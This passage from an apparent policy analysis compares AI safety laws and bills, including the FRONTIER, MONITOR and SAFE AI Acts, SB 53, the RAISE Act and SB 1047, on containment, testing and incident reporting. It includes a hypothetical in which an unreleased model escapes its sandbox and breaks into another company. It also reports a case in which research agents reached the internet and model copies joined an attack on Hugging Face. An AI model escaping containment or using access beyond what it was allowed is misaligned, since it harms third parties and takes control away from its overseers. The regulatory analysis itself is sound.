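The framework would have to cover the security of unreleased weights, but the July text doesn't specifically require developers to contain models during tests. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add containment language because of the Hugging Face incident.

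Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the new version has no binding federal safety standards and doesn't override stronger state laws. Obernolte, who co-led the original, hasn't formally joined it. Losing a Republican sponsor may affect the bill's future more than its wording does.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing one. Independent organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

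Because the approval requirement starts at release, it would give the public very little protection against dangerous experiments, though strong protection against dangerous products. It might even encourage a company to use a model only internally, which would postpone approval indefinitely. That would depend on how valuable the model was inside the company and how the government used its power to block dangerous models.

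Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act is still a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican, so it is the only one of the three current proposals with formal support from both parties.

As Hashim and colleagues describe the proposal, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and run the main tests before a model is deployed internally or externally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. A model that staff were about to use for coding would therefore need testing even if the company had decided never to sell it.

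Parts of the draft apply earlier in development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop frontier models. It could also require a specified amount of human oversight. A limit on resources would have to apply during training, and Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Of the proposals, this comes closest to Amodei's plan for slowing the use of new models to build their successors.

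The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, although a victim would still need to find out whose model it was.

Most of these measures would start 18 months after the draft became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have a true automated AI researcher. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but until the other measures began, the government wouldn't have evaluators inside the companies to identify dangerous models.

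### One case under each law

Suppose an American company with billions in revenue trains an exploratory model from scratch, using more than 10^26 operations, and has no plans to release it. No staff use it for their work. During a hacking test, the model escapes its sandbox, breaks into another company and copies private files. Nobody is injured, and the damage costs a few million dollars to repair.

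The table shows which duties each law would impose, treating the proposals and the vetoed SB 1047 as if they were fully in effect. The entry for the FRONTIER Act uses the July text. "Uncertain" means that lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer or that the proposal's public description leaves it open.

| Law or proposal | Before the test | During the break-in | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
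| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably none, because of the research exemptions | None specific to AI | Probably none. **Uncertain** if the escape ended the exemption |
| SB 53 (California) | Follow the published framework and protect the weights as it describes. **Uncertain** whether a test is "internal use" | Follow the framework's plan for incidents. Tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably no incident report. **Uncertain** if the model deceived its developer. Summarise any assessment of internal-use risk |
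| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement | Follow the framework's plan for incidents | Probably no incident report. If one is due, it is due within 72 hours |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before training: security, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol | Follow the protocol, including its conditions for a shutdown | Report within 72 hours if the event increased the risk of critical harm. **Uncertain** whether it did |
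| FRONTIER Act (July text) | File a disclosure statement, follow the framework and accept an annual audit. Continuing outside assessment if the developer is very large | Obey any emergency order. **Uncertain** whether the danger is great enough for one | Probably report within 72 hours as a loss of control. **Uncertain** because the bill doesn't define the term |
| MONITOR Act | No approval needed without a release. **Uncertain** whether other duties apply | **Uncertain** | **Uncertain** |
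| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Any limits that CAISI sets on development. **Uncertain** whether a test counts as internal deployment and needs government testing first | Obey any emergency halting order | Probably liable to the company that the model attacked |

The case assumes that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it were just below that threshold, the entries for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act would be empty unless another model had already made the company a frontier developer. Even then, the company wouldn't have to report the incident.

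The case is also simpler than the real one because it assumes that no released model took part. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public when copies of it with reduced safeguards joined the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's research exemption is much weaker for a model that is on sale in Europe, since the Commission treats later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, so if the Code's five-day deadline applied, it had until 25 July to report. The Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI then, because the Commission's enforcement powers began eight days later.

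Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a report on the attack would have been due by 23 July. OpenAI told the public two days earlier, so the deadline would have changed little. But OpenAI staff had noticed around 26 May that agents in a research run had found a way onto the internet. If that was a loss of control and the model was large enough, the bill would have required OpenAI to tell the government by about 29 May, six weeks before agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have answered that a few agents looking for files online didn't amount to losing control of a model, and the bill has no definition that would settle the question.
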